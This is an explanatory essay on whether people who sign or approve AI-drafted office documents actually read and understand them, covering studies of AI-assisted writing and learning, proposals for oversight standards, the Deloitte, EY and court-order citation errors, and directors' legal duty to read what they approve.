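An AI system can compare all 20 pages of the supplier report with every file in the folder, at little cost and without getting bored. Few organisations would pay a person to do that for each report. In many offices, the realistic alternative is that nobody checks the report against its sources, so judging the AI against a human reader is often misleading.

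Even an unimpressive checker could then be useful. The managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues found 41 percent of the errors in AI-labelled drafts. If an AI checker found 40 percent of the errors they missed, the total would rise to 65 percent. If the managers also became less attentive, by the same proportion as the people who followed the robot, they would find 32 percent themselves and the total would be 59 percent, still well above 41. These totals are only illustrative, because the AI checker's 40 percent is an assumption.

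Direct evidence on office documents is harder to find. In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) present a tool that assesses documents against an organisation's criteria and links each judgment to a passage in the text. They demonstrate it on one research paper but do not measure how many errors it finds or whether people would have missed them. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people and AI checkers the same reports with planted errors and count the errors only the AI found.

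Several models may also be more useful for raising doubts than for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. An office that sends disagreements to a person, instead of accepting the majority answer, could catch cases where the majority is wrong but another model is right. The person would have to investigate many false alarms, and would get no warning when all the models make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that checking for contradictions will not reveal a shared error that is internally consistent.

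The order of the checks matters too. Zhang and colleagues' tool requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's, then shows the two side by side. This should keep people from just deferring to the AI, but it saves them no reading, so a busy office will be tempted to switch it off.

### Choosing the next reviewer

Many managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment asked for another reviewer. An extra reviewer helps most if they have information that the others lack. A buyer who phoned the second plant could have fixed the problem with the supplier report without reading it, but a senior colleague who received the same briefing as the director could not have, however experienced or careful.

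Even when all the reviewers have the same files, it can help if they use different methods. One reviewer could trace each important claim in the draft to its source, while another works out a risk rating from the folder before opening the draft. AI is better suited to the tracing, which is mostly matching, but it needs the original files. With only the report, it would be in the same position as the department head. Switching to another company's model changes the method much less, judging by how often the leading models fail together.

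The experiment with individual feedback suggests that reviewers also work harder when others can tell what they contributed. An organisation can arrange this by making one person solely responsible for a named part of the document, but then only that person can catch the errors in it. Three people who each check a third of a report and find half of the errors there will find 50 percent overall, fewer than the 67 percent found by three people who read everything and rely on each other. Splitting the work finds more errors only if the extra time and responsibility raise each person's detection rate above 67 percent.

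Splitting by page also creates gaps, because whoever had page 14 might not have had the auditor's letter. Assigning questions would be better. One named person would have to find out whether the backup plant can take over production, using whatever files or phone calls that requires, and write down the answer before seeing what the draft says.

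## What do the people who sign and decide still understand?

People who have AI write for them tend to remember and understand less of the text, though those who question the AI about its work may understand it well. People who learn from an AI synthesis also seem to gain shallower knowledge than people who look things up themselves. Both findings come from students, programmers and paid participants, so they are only indirect evidence about managers. An approver doesn't need to understand most of a document, but does need to know which gaps in their understanding could change the decision.

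### People who send what AI wrote

The best-known evidence about senders comes from an essay-writing experiment. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people, mostly students at universities near Boston, into three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, another could search the web but not use AI, and the third had no outside help. Everyone had 20 minutes to write about a question such as whether having too many choices is a problem. Soon afterwards, an interviewer asked them to quote any sentence from their essay without looking at it. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of the 18 failed, compared with two in each of the other groups.

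The 83 percent figure is widely cited, usually without its context. Rathbone's post on the website of the software company Atlassian doesn't mention that it comes from the first of three sessions, when nobody expected the question. In the second session, four of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote correctly, and in the third, six could not. The other groups had two failures each in each of these sessions. With so few people, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. People who expect a question evidently prepare for it, though not necessarily by understanding more. Some ChatGPT users in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* complained that "long sentences make it hard to memorize".

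Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, doubt that reciting one sentence shows much about learning. The interviewer also asked people to summarise their main arguments, which would have been a better test, but Kosmyna and colleagues do not report the answers. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study needed about 159 participants. The shortfall is a serious problem for the measurements of brain activity and for the fourth session, which only 18 people attended. It matters less for the first session, where the difference between 15 failures and two is too large to attribute to chance.

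They also point out that people who searched the web could quote their essays as well as people with no help, which does not fit the idea that any outside help weakens memory. Web searchers still had to compose their own sentences, which may explain why they could quote them. On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers caution that the results may not apply beyond essays written in an educational setting.

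After the first session, nine of the 18 ChatGPT users regarded their essay as entirely their own, and at least six of those nine could not quote it. An employee could likewise sign an AI-drafted report, sincerely believing it to be their own work, without being able to quote it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to all of them. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

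People who had worked with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who had worked without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The gap was largest on debugging, the part of the quiz closest to reviewing because it involves finding and diagnosing errors. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate the harm.

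The scores of people with the assistant varied a great deal according to how they used it:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
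| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the curious or capable ones might have scored well anyway. But the comparison between the groups that scored 86 and 39 percent is suggestive, because both had the assistant write the code. Someone who received only the finished code might not have been able to tell which programmers understood it.

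The analyst in the supplier case could have asked the AI system why it rated the risk "moderate". A correct answer would have pointed to the brochure, and the analyst might then have looked for better evidence.

Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new and tested them immediately afterwards. An analyst who has assessed suppliers for years might lose less by delegating a draft. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cautions that nobody has shown that AI erodes skill formation across whole populations. Records of AI use cover tasks and outputs, but not whether users could later do the work alone.

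### People who read only the synthesis

The department head and the director wrote nothing and read condensed versions of other people's work, so research on learning from AI answers applies to them more closely. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, comparing people who learned about a topic from an AI synthesis with people who used ordinary web search. The results support their theory that a synthesis leads to shallower knowledge, even when it contains the same core facts as the search results. They explain that web searchers learn by having to find sources and put them together.

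Participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 evaluators rated it without knowing how the writers had done their research. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that evaluators found the advice from AI users less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. In a document chain, one person's shallow knowledge could therefore make the next person's document worse. However, the evaluators judged how useful the advice seemed, not whether it was correct.

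PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. The early experiments used hypothetical situations, such as advising a friend, although the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants personally. A director who must defend a decision has more reason than these participants to think hard about a summary.

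The experiments also resemble the analyst's choice more than the department head's. Participants could search or read an AI answer, much as an analyst can explore a folder of files or read an AI synthesis of it. The department head could read a one-page summary or a 20-page report, both of which were already syntheses.

None of these experiments compares workplace decisions made from AI summaries with decisions made from the source documents. The result would probably depend on how much time people had. Someone with five minutes may well decide better after carefully reading one accurate page than after skimming 20, but with an hour they should do better with the full report, especially if someone asks a question that the summary does not cover.

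### How much does an approver need to understand?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a minimum that they call the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. It is the least a person in a particular role must understand, while working with AI, for their oversight to mean anything. Someone above the threshold has three capacities:

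- verification, the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions behind fluent language;
- reconstruction, the ability to rebuild the reasoning when the system fails or misleads;
- boundary awareness, the ability to recognise missing evidence or serious uncertainty and stop the process.

Strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another. A person below the threshold provides what Lin and colleagues call empty oversight, because they can still approve things but cannot govern them. People can meet the threshold without being able to do all the work by hand. A doctor, for instance, must be able to detect contradictions and know when to escalate a case, but need not diagnose every patient without AI. To check whether people meet the threshold, Lin and colleagues suggest testing them without AI help, for example by having clinicians review a patient's chart that contains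 planted errors.

Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls far enough, but they do not measure that threshold for any job. Sterz and colleagues instead treat effectiveness as a continuum and think that the knowledge an overseer needs varies with the context. The two views can be reconciled, since an organisation can set a minimum on a continuous scale. It would still have to decide where to set that minimum, and Bodkin and colleagues object that Lin and colleagues offer a general principle without specifying how to apply it to the development of advanced AI.

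Reconstruction is the hardest of the three to apply to a director. Lin and colleagues say the threshold does not require full reconstruction, but they still expect people to rebuild a task's assumptions and trade-offs without an automated summary. A director who had to do this for ten suppliers would have little reason to employ analysts. Where people cannot reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues recommend redesigning the system, narrowing the person's role, or giving the responsibility to someone who can understand the work.

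### Gaps that matter and gaps that do not

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical standard for directors. It covers decisions about whether to deploy advanced AI. These may rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that this no longer follows when AI can produce a coherent case that nobody understands.

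They propose that the decision-maker write a statement defending the claim that he or she understands enough to make this particular decision. The evidence is that the person can reason through the argument, explain it, predict how it would hold up if something changed, challenge it, and revise it. For each part of the case, the person also declares whether they grasp it directly or are relying on someone else. Relying on others is acceptable if the person knows what role that part plays and has defensible grounds for trusting whoever worked on it.

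The statement includes a register of gaps in the decision-maker's understanding, which Barrett and colleagues call a "residual-incomprehension register". Each entry records how well the decision-maker understands an item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. A gap is harmless if the decision does not depend on understanding that item. Otherwise, the decision-maker must close the gap, have a good reason to rely on someone else, or not make the decision.

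The director's register for the pump-seal supplier might look like this:

| Item | Director's grasp | Does the approval depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the supplier makes the seals | None | No | Record the gap and move on |
| Where the company draws the line between "moderate" and "high" risk | Partial | Yes | Ask the department head |
| What the "backup" is and how soon it could start | Role only | Yes | Find out, or postpone approval |
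| What evidence supports the claim of a backup | None | Yes | Ask the analyst for the source |

The director can fill in this table without reading all 20 pages or personally investigating the second plant. But the analyst's name on the report is a poor reason to trust the claim. A better reason would be the analyst's confirmation that independent evidence supports it. To confirm this honestly, the analyst would have to go back to the folder, which contains the auditor's letter.

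The register's main weakness is that people can list only the gaps they notice. "Backup in place" sounds like a settled fact, so a director might believe there is nothing more to understand. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, cites research in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material correlated only weakly with their measured understanding. In a four-week experiment that Rathbone describes, 67 people used AI to check news, and about a quarter of them believed they were improving while their unaided accuracy was getting worse.

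Barrett and colleagues suggest checking every claim against a fixed set of prompts, a method borrowed from industrial hazard studies. Prompts such as "late" and "none" would lead the director to ask how long the backup would take to start and what would happen without one. They also recommend investigating any vague sense of unease and asking whether a case seems coherent only because someone left out awkward facts. The director could not have known from the briefing that such a fact existed, but could have asked whether any evidence pointed the other way.

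No one yet knows whether any of this improves decisions. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented robotics company and a published argument about the dangers of advanced AI. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. In an office, the register could also become another document that AI writes and nobody reads. Lin and colleagues warn that people answer such prompts with generic phrases when their employer rewards speed.

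### What an organisation loses when nobody knows the reasons

Suppose the second plant is open after all and "moderate" is the right rating. The company has made a sound decision, but if nobody knows what the rating depends on, the company may have trouble defending or updating that decision.

A gap in someone's understanding may not show until they are asked a second question. Bodkin and colleagues give the example of an invented team responsible for software that runs AI experiments and automatically promotes the best result. The team leader explains the design well and, when asked what happens to an experiment that stops early, says the software would exclude it. A colleague then checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. An unfinished experiment could therefore beat finished ones on scores it never produced, and nobody on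 the team knows whether this has happened. Similarly, the director could describe the supplier briefing fluently until someone asked where the backup was.

In another invented example, an engineer does not know what caused a strange test result but can name three plausible causes, explain the decision to put off investigating, and point to a log that records it. Bodkin and colleagues would pass this engineer on understanding, despite flaws in the analysis. Someone who knows the limits of their knowledge can at least tell a colleague where to look.

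Revising a decision also requires knowing its reasons. If the company doubles its order, the risk may no longer be moderate, depending on whether the second plant could supply twice as many seals. Someone who knows that the rating was based on that plant can ask about its capacity. Otherwise, they must either repeat the whole assessment or assume that nothing important has changed.

The same knowledge helps people notice when circumstances change. If the plant closes a year later, a buyer may read about it in a trade magazine, but they will realise it matters only if they know the company was counting on that plant.

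### Can written records replace memory?

One could reply that nobody has to remember the reasons as long as they are on file. Organisations have always kept records because people forget, misremember and leave. AI strengthens this reply because it can search years of documents in seconds. The supplier case seems to support it, since the auditor's letter was in the folder all along.

But a search can recover only what somebody recorded. The report relied on a brochure, and nobody at the company decided that a brochure was good enough evidence. A year later, an AI system might offer a plausible explanation for a choice that nobody made. Rathbone observes that AI text describes what exists well but tends to lose the reasons for it, including the options people tried and rejected. This is one practitioner's impression, and a writer who knows the reasons can easily add them. Lin and colleagues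 call it "structural forgetting" when institutions stop documenting their reasoning and defer to AI outputs.

A genuine record can also fail to show what the signer understood. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) distinguishes the integrity of a log from its ability to establish a particular fact. A secure approval system could prove that the director signed on a certain day and that nobody altered the entry afterwards, but not that the director knew what the backup was. When AI takes the notes of a meeting that hardly anyone attended, there may be nobody who could correct them.

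Records do not by themselves alert anyone to a change. Software could watch for news about the second plant and alert people to it, but only if someone had recognized that the plant was important and set up the search. Interpreting search results also takes judgment. A search for the plant would find both the brochure and the auditor's letter, and the reader would need to understand why the letter deserves more weight.

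A useful record could be very short: "Moderate, because a second plant can take over within six weeks. Source: supplier's brochure, unchecked. Reconsider if the plant closes." An analyst writing those lines without AI would have had to find out where the six-week figure came from, and might have been embarrassed to send a report that said "unchecked".

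## When unread AI text has caused trouble, who answered for it?

In four well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, a firm or a judge answered publicly for faulty text, but the known consequences were mostly mild. Deloitte Australia repaid 22 percent of its fee, and EY Canada took down a report. Two American judges replaced their orders and took action over the junior staff who had used AI. Outsiders found the errors in all four cases, so these cases are probably not typical of unread documents.

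| Document | Who drafted it | Whose name was on it | Who first read it closely | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report to an Australian government department | Deloitte staff, using AI for citations and a case summary | Deloitte | A university researcher | Partial refund, corrected report, apology |
| EY Canada's report on loyalty schemes | Unclear, but the text looks AI-written | Two partners and a senior manager | A company that sells a citation checker | Report withdrawn |
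| Judge Neals's ruling | Court staff, including an intern who used ChatGPT | Judge Neals | The defendants' lawyers | Ruling replaced, action over the intern |
| Judge Wingate's order | A law clerk, using Perplexity | Judge Wingate | The defendants | Order replaced, action over the clerk |

### Deloitte's invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

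Emails that DEWR (2025) released under freedom-of-information law show that a department official checked the report's footnotes and sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems three days before the report was due. Nine were broken links. But the report also cited a book that did not exist, in a footnote that had no link to test.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the media about the errors, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August, a journalist asked the department about several works that seemed not to exist. That same day, Deloitte wrote to the department, saying the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation in the main text. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

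In its first corrections, Deloitte replaced six references to the nonexistent book with references to one real chapter by three authors. It replaced a nonexistent article about social security with one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. These changes suggest that the cited works had contributed little to the report, since writers who had taken their claims from a source would presumably have known which one.

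The department then checked the citations line by line but still seems to have missed an error. It accepted one article as accurately cited in both of Deloitte's documents, although Deloitte attributed it to the *Monash University Law Review* in one and the *UNSW Law Journal Forum* in the other.

In a letter, DEWR (2025) complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had also used it to summarise the court case and to complete and format citations, and had admitted this to the Department of Finance. DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

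After a review directed by its chief risk officer, Deloitte corrected the report but stood by the report's findings. The corrected version appeared just before a long weekend and removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes (Tadros and Karp, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, 2025). Deloitte apologised to the head of the department on 14 October (Deloitte, 2025). In December, the government was still reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

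The released papers black out the names of Deloitte's staff, so they do not show who drafted the faulty passages or who approved them.

### EY's report on loyalty schemes

In late 2025, EY Canada published a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes, which it used to market its cybersecurity services. The following May, GPTZero, which sells software that looks for invented references, revealed the report's errors in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. It had been scanning public reports from consulting firms, and one of its staff checked the results by hand. According to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*, 16 of the report's 27 citations were invented.

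A careful reader could have found the errors without the software. On page 4, the report values all loyalty points at $200 billion and estimates that people leave 30 to 50 percent of them unused. On page 10, it gives $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. Almost all the web addresses in the list of sources were broken or fake.

EY's report cites a McKinsey study that does not exist, and GPTZero found the same citation in a blog post from six months earlier. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all repeated false information from EY's report, and a *Canberra Times* article that referred to it ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers.

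EY removed the report and told the *Financial Times*, in a story reposted by BIIA, that it was "reviewing the circumstances that led to this article's publication". It added that the report was not connected to work for any client, so there was no client to demand a refund. In the quoted statement, EY did not explain how its staff produced the report or whether the three people named on it had read it.

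### Two court orders

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued a ruling in a lawsuit over the shares of the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about errors in the ruling, and Neals withdrew it the next day. In August he issued a new ruling, in which he refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter to Neals. According to Grassley (2025), the first ruling attributed two quotations to the defendants that its sources did not contain, misquoted earlier decisions, and misstated how some cases had ended.

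Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. An early draft had then gone onto the public record by mistake, without the usual review. Grassley had complained that the August ruling did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals replied by quoting a footnote on page 10 that did mention it.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi gave a similar explanation for a temporary restraining order of 20 July. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it, and Wingate (2025) wrote that an early draft had gone out without review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight". The defendants asked for a correction, and a new order replaced the old one after three days. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists errors in the two judges' orders,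 including misquoted state law and references to people who did not appear in the case.

Both judges wrote that they had taken "appropriate action" over the person who used AI, without saying what it was. Neals also put in writing a ban on AI drafting and research that had previously been verbal. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases.

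Accounts differ on whether the judges had approved the faulty orders. Grassley told the Senate that they had, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the judges described drafts that skipped the review process. If the judges are right, they never gave these orders a final review, not even a quick one. The parties could not have known that, because each order went out in a judge's name. The New Jersey ruling stood for 22 days before the lawyers wrote in, and apparently nobody in the judge's office had noticed that the wrong version was public.

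### The cases nobody hears about

These errors all became public because someone other than the author or the intended recipient caught them. The Department of Finance learned of Deloitte's errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. The outsiders who found errors had unusual reasons to look. The defendants' lawyers wanted to find faults in a ruling, Rudge worked in the relevant field, and GPTZero had a product to advertise.

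The known cases are a biased sample, because a faulty document comes to light only if somebody outside the chain can read it and has a reason to. Suppose organisations produce 1,000 documents with serious errors that their reviewers miss. If 50 are public and outsiders closely read one in ten of those, five cases will come to light. Anyone who counted only those five would conclude that the problem was rare and confined to public documents.

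Some errors are also easier to expose than others. An outsider can show in minutes that a book does not exist, but nobody outside the company in the supplier case could have compared page 14 with the auditor's letter. The Deloitte report also had a subtler error. The journalist pointed out that it used an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney to support a recommendation that the article seemed to argue against. Deloitte corrected the article's title but called the conflict "largely academic". The public record of AI errors therefore probably overrepresents invented references relative to misused sources.

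Surveys suggest that people fail to check AI work much more often than the handful of public scandals would indicate. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, surveyed 32,352 workers in 47 countries and found that 66 percent of those who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes people who did so only once, and much of the output may have been fine.

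If the last reader in a chain is another AI system, a case is even less likely to emerge. Three chatbots used EY's report without exposing its errors. In the supplier case, suppose purchasing software read the "moderate" rating and ordered more seals. If the deliveries then stopped, the company might blame the supplier and never reopen the report. GPTZero's scan shows that AI can also help expose errors when someone asks it to, but outsiders can scan only what organisations publish.

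Known cases may also mislead readers about who answers for errors, because in these cases a journalist, a competitor for attention or a senator demanded an explanation. When a faulty report stays inside a company, there may be nobody to demand one.

### Being named, being answerable and being liable

The person named on a document is not necessarily answerable for it, that is, able and obliged to explain it. Nor are they necessarily liable, which means having to bear a cost or penalty if it is wrong. In a small firm one owner might be all three, but in these cases the roles came apart:

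- EY named three people on its report, but the firm gave the public explanation.
- Deloitte bore the financial cost as a firm, while the released papers hide the names of the individuals involved.
- Neals was named on the ruling and explained it to the Senate, but the only person he reported taking action over was an intern whose name was not on it.

When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. Deloitte's report is an example. Somebody used AI for the citations, others presumably reviewed the draft, and a government official tested the links. Each could say that catching the invented book was someone else's job.

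The contract made this easier to resolve, because Deloitte owed the department a sound report whoever wrote the footnotes. The department did not have to find out which employee had failed. Holding the firm liable also gives it a reason to find out who inside it deserves blame.

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a different danger, the *moral crumple zone*, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system that they had little power to control. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the impact of a crash.

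None of the four cases is a clear example. The intern chose to use ChatGPT against the rules, and the judges, the consultants and the EY partners could all have opened the cited sources. The director in the supplier case comes closer, having signed a decision without access to the evidence. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed foreclosure papers too fast to read them, might also qualify, though he had more control over his signature than an operator has over a failing machine.

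Blame can also shift onto the AI itself, as it seemed to do among some of the managers whom Wiles and colleagues tested.

### A signature without a judgment

In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) argues that naming a responsible person is not enough. The main example is a company that buys an AI system to rank job applicants by how likely they are to be "high performers". A recruiter can overrule the ranking, and the company can say who approved each decision. But no one at the company, including the recruiter, ever considered what "high performer" should mean.

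Walton distinguishes two gaps in responsibility. In the more familiar one, nobody is connected closely enough to the outcome to be held responsible. In the other, which Walton calls the *answerability gap*, many people are, but none of them made the judgment that would justify holding them responsible. The philosopher Kiener argues that harms involving AI usually leave too many responsible parties, not too few. Walton accepts this but replies that many people can each adopt a decision already made by someone else.

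To close the gap, people must exercise judgment at five points:

- what the work is for;
- what standard it has to meet;
- how to verify it;
- whether to accept it and act on it;
- whether to stand behind the final version.

Different people can handle different points, even if AI writes every word. Walton's example of success is a doctor who has AI draft a clinical note. The medical profession has set the standards, and the doctor corrects the draft against what happened with the patient before signing it. Walton, who runs a company that builds AI systems, used AI to help draft the paper and states that he checked every claim and citation against primary sources.

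Walton thinks that when nobody has exercised this judgment, blaming the person who signed is closer to scapegoating than to accountability. The blame runs "downhill" to whoever is most junior and easiest to replace, rather than spreading evenly among everyone involved. The organisation can then put someone else in the same position without changing anything else.

The judges' cases partly support this prediction, since both took action over junior staff. But Neals's intern had broken a rule, so the action was not necessarily scapegoating, and both judges also changed their procedures. In the Deloitte case, the firm bore the visible consequences, although junior staff may have suffered out of public view.

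Walton's five points help locate what went wrong. Deloitte may well have thought hard about the purpose of its review and the standards it should meet, and the team had interviewed people and analysed computer code. The clear failure was in verifying and accepting the citations. Someone at the firm might therefore have been able to defend the main recommendations but not page 58, which contained the faulty summary of the court case.

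The argument is less convincing about blame. Walton's recruiter inherited a questionable idea of merit that nobody had pointed out. The people who signed these documents mostly failed at the more ordinary task of checking whether a source existed. If they had the time, sources and authority to check, their failure to do so is a reason to blame them rather than excuse them. Walton says the recruiter has "control in abundance", which makes it harder to see why blaming such a person would be scapegoating.

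Walton's best reply is that the employer often decided how much checking was possible. That applies to a junior employee who has to approve 400 documents a day, but much less to two partners at EY, who could presumably have delayed a marketing report.

### Holding the signer strictly responsible

The opposing view is that whoever signs a document should answer for its errors, even those they didn't write or know about. This gives signers a reason to read the document and avoids arguments about who was careless. People who accept the authority or fee that comes with signing also have little reason to object to the responsibility.

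Courts come close to this view. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes guidance stating that judges, and anyone else who approves the use of AI, are accountable for all work done with its help. Lawyers who sign a filing vouch for its legal basis and risk penalties if that basis is inadequate. Grassley cites a lawyer who had to pay $5,000 over a motion with eight citations to nonexistent cases, and argues that judges should meet at least as high a standard as lawyers. Wingate accepted that it was his job to ensure the accuracy of every case cited in his orders. The letters mention no penalty for either judge.

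Strict responsibility is fair only to people who could have read the document and refused to sign it. Punishing the director for the closed plant would be harsh if the company gave the director only a two-sentence summary. But the threat of punishment might make the director demand the source before signing, which is what supporters of strict responsibility want. The rule is easier to defend when it applies to the organisation, which decides how much time and information its signers get.

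It is less certain whether penalties make people read AI text. Courts had been penalising lawyers for invented citations well before April 2026, when the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York court for a filing that misquoted the bankruptcy code and cited cases incorrectly. One failure does not show that penalties are useless, since there might have been many more without them.

A penalty also works only if somebody finds the error. Deloitte's final report had 141 footnotes. At ten minutes per footnote and A$300 an hour, checking them all would have cost about A$7,000. The refund was A$97,587, so the check was worth paying for if there was more than about a 7 percent chance that the report contained such errors and an outsider would expose them. For an internal report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be about A$7 million to justify the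 same check. Few employees could pay that, so an employer who wants signers to read internal documents would do better to make errors more likely to be found.

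## Does the law accept a review in which nobody read the document?

Courts and regulators that have faced this question have usually decided that a signature is not enough if the signer did not read the document. Company directors must read and understand the accounts they approve. In the EU, an automated dismissal still counts as automated if a manager only clicks a button to approve it. But most office documents fall outside such rules, and even where a rule applies, it can be hard to prove that a named reviewer did not read the document.

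### A merger agreement that no director had read

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, the Supreme Court of Delaware considered a board that sold its company without reading the contract. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, proposed a price of $55 a share to the investor Jay Pritzker, then called a board meeting for the next day. He spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no written summary or valuation, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late to study. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

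The court held that the directors had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them". The directors pointed out that $55 was far above the market price of about $38, but the court replied that a premium does not show a price is fair when nobody has valued the company. The directors were at fault for how they decided, whether or not $55 was a bad price.

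Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The court said such a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that Van Gorkom's talk did not, because he did not know the essential terms of the document he was describing. By that standard, how well a summary supports a decision depends on how well its author knows the original.

The casebook's editor describes this as the only case in which Delaware courts made directors with no conflict of interest pay damages for carelessness. The state legislature then let companies rule out such damages in their charters, and most now do. The editor doubts that a Delaware court would hold directors liable on the same facts today.

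### Directors who had the accounts in front of them

*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned the directors of the property group Centro. Centro's 2007 accounts classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion. The directors had the relevant documents and had received monthly reports on the company's borrowing. Management had assured them that the accounts met accounting standards, and the auditors, PwC, had cleared the accounts.

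Justice John Middleton called the directors "intelligent, experienced and conscientious people" but still found that all seven had breached their duty of care. He held that each director must read, understand and focus on the financial statements before approving them, using the knowledge that a person in that position has or should have. Directors may leave the preparation of accounts to others and need not recheck every figure, but they must compare the accounts with what they know about the company. In this case, the accounts included a plain-English note on when a debt counts as short-term, and the directors knew, or should have known, that large debts were coming due.

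The directors argued that they had too much to read. The annual accounts were, by one description, more than 3,000 pages long. Middleton answered that a board can control what it receives and can take more time if it needs to. He added that volume might be an excuse "for less significant documents, but not for financial statements". A director who approves ten supplier ratings from a short briefing therefore has a better defence than one who approves the annual accounts without reading them.

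An expert witness said that non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the company, rarely catch a failure to comply with accounting standards. Middleton accepted that this might be so but did not think it removed directors' duty to read the accounts.

The consequences were modest, as in many of the cases of unread AI text. In a later ruling, Middleton imposed no fine or ban on the non-executive directors. He fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the chief financial officer from managing companies for two years.

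### AI summaries of board papers

In March 2026, Justice Michael Lee of the same court became one of the first judges to discuss directors who use AI to read for them. In the case, *ASIC v Bekier*, the non-executive directors of the casino company Star Entertainment argued that nobody could realistically read their board papers in full. Hanrahan (2026) writes in *ASIC and The Star* that this argument "must and did fail".

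Lee saw nothing wrong in principle with AI help but objected to directors privately relying on AI summaries without a policy agreed by the board. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* quotes his conclusion that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment", and that the duty of care remains personal. Shadow AI Watch (2026) points out that these remarks were not needed to decide the case, so they do not bind later courts. Nobody's liability depended on the use of AI.

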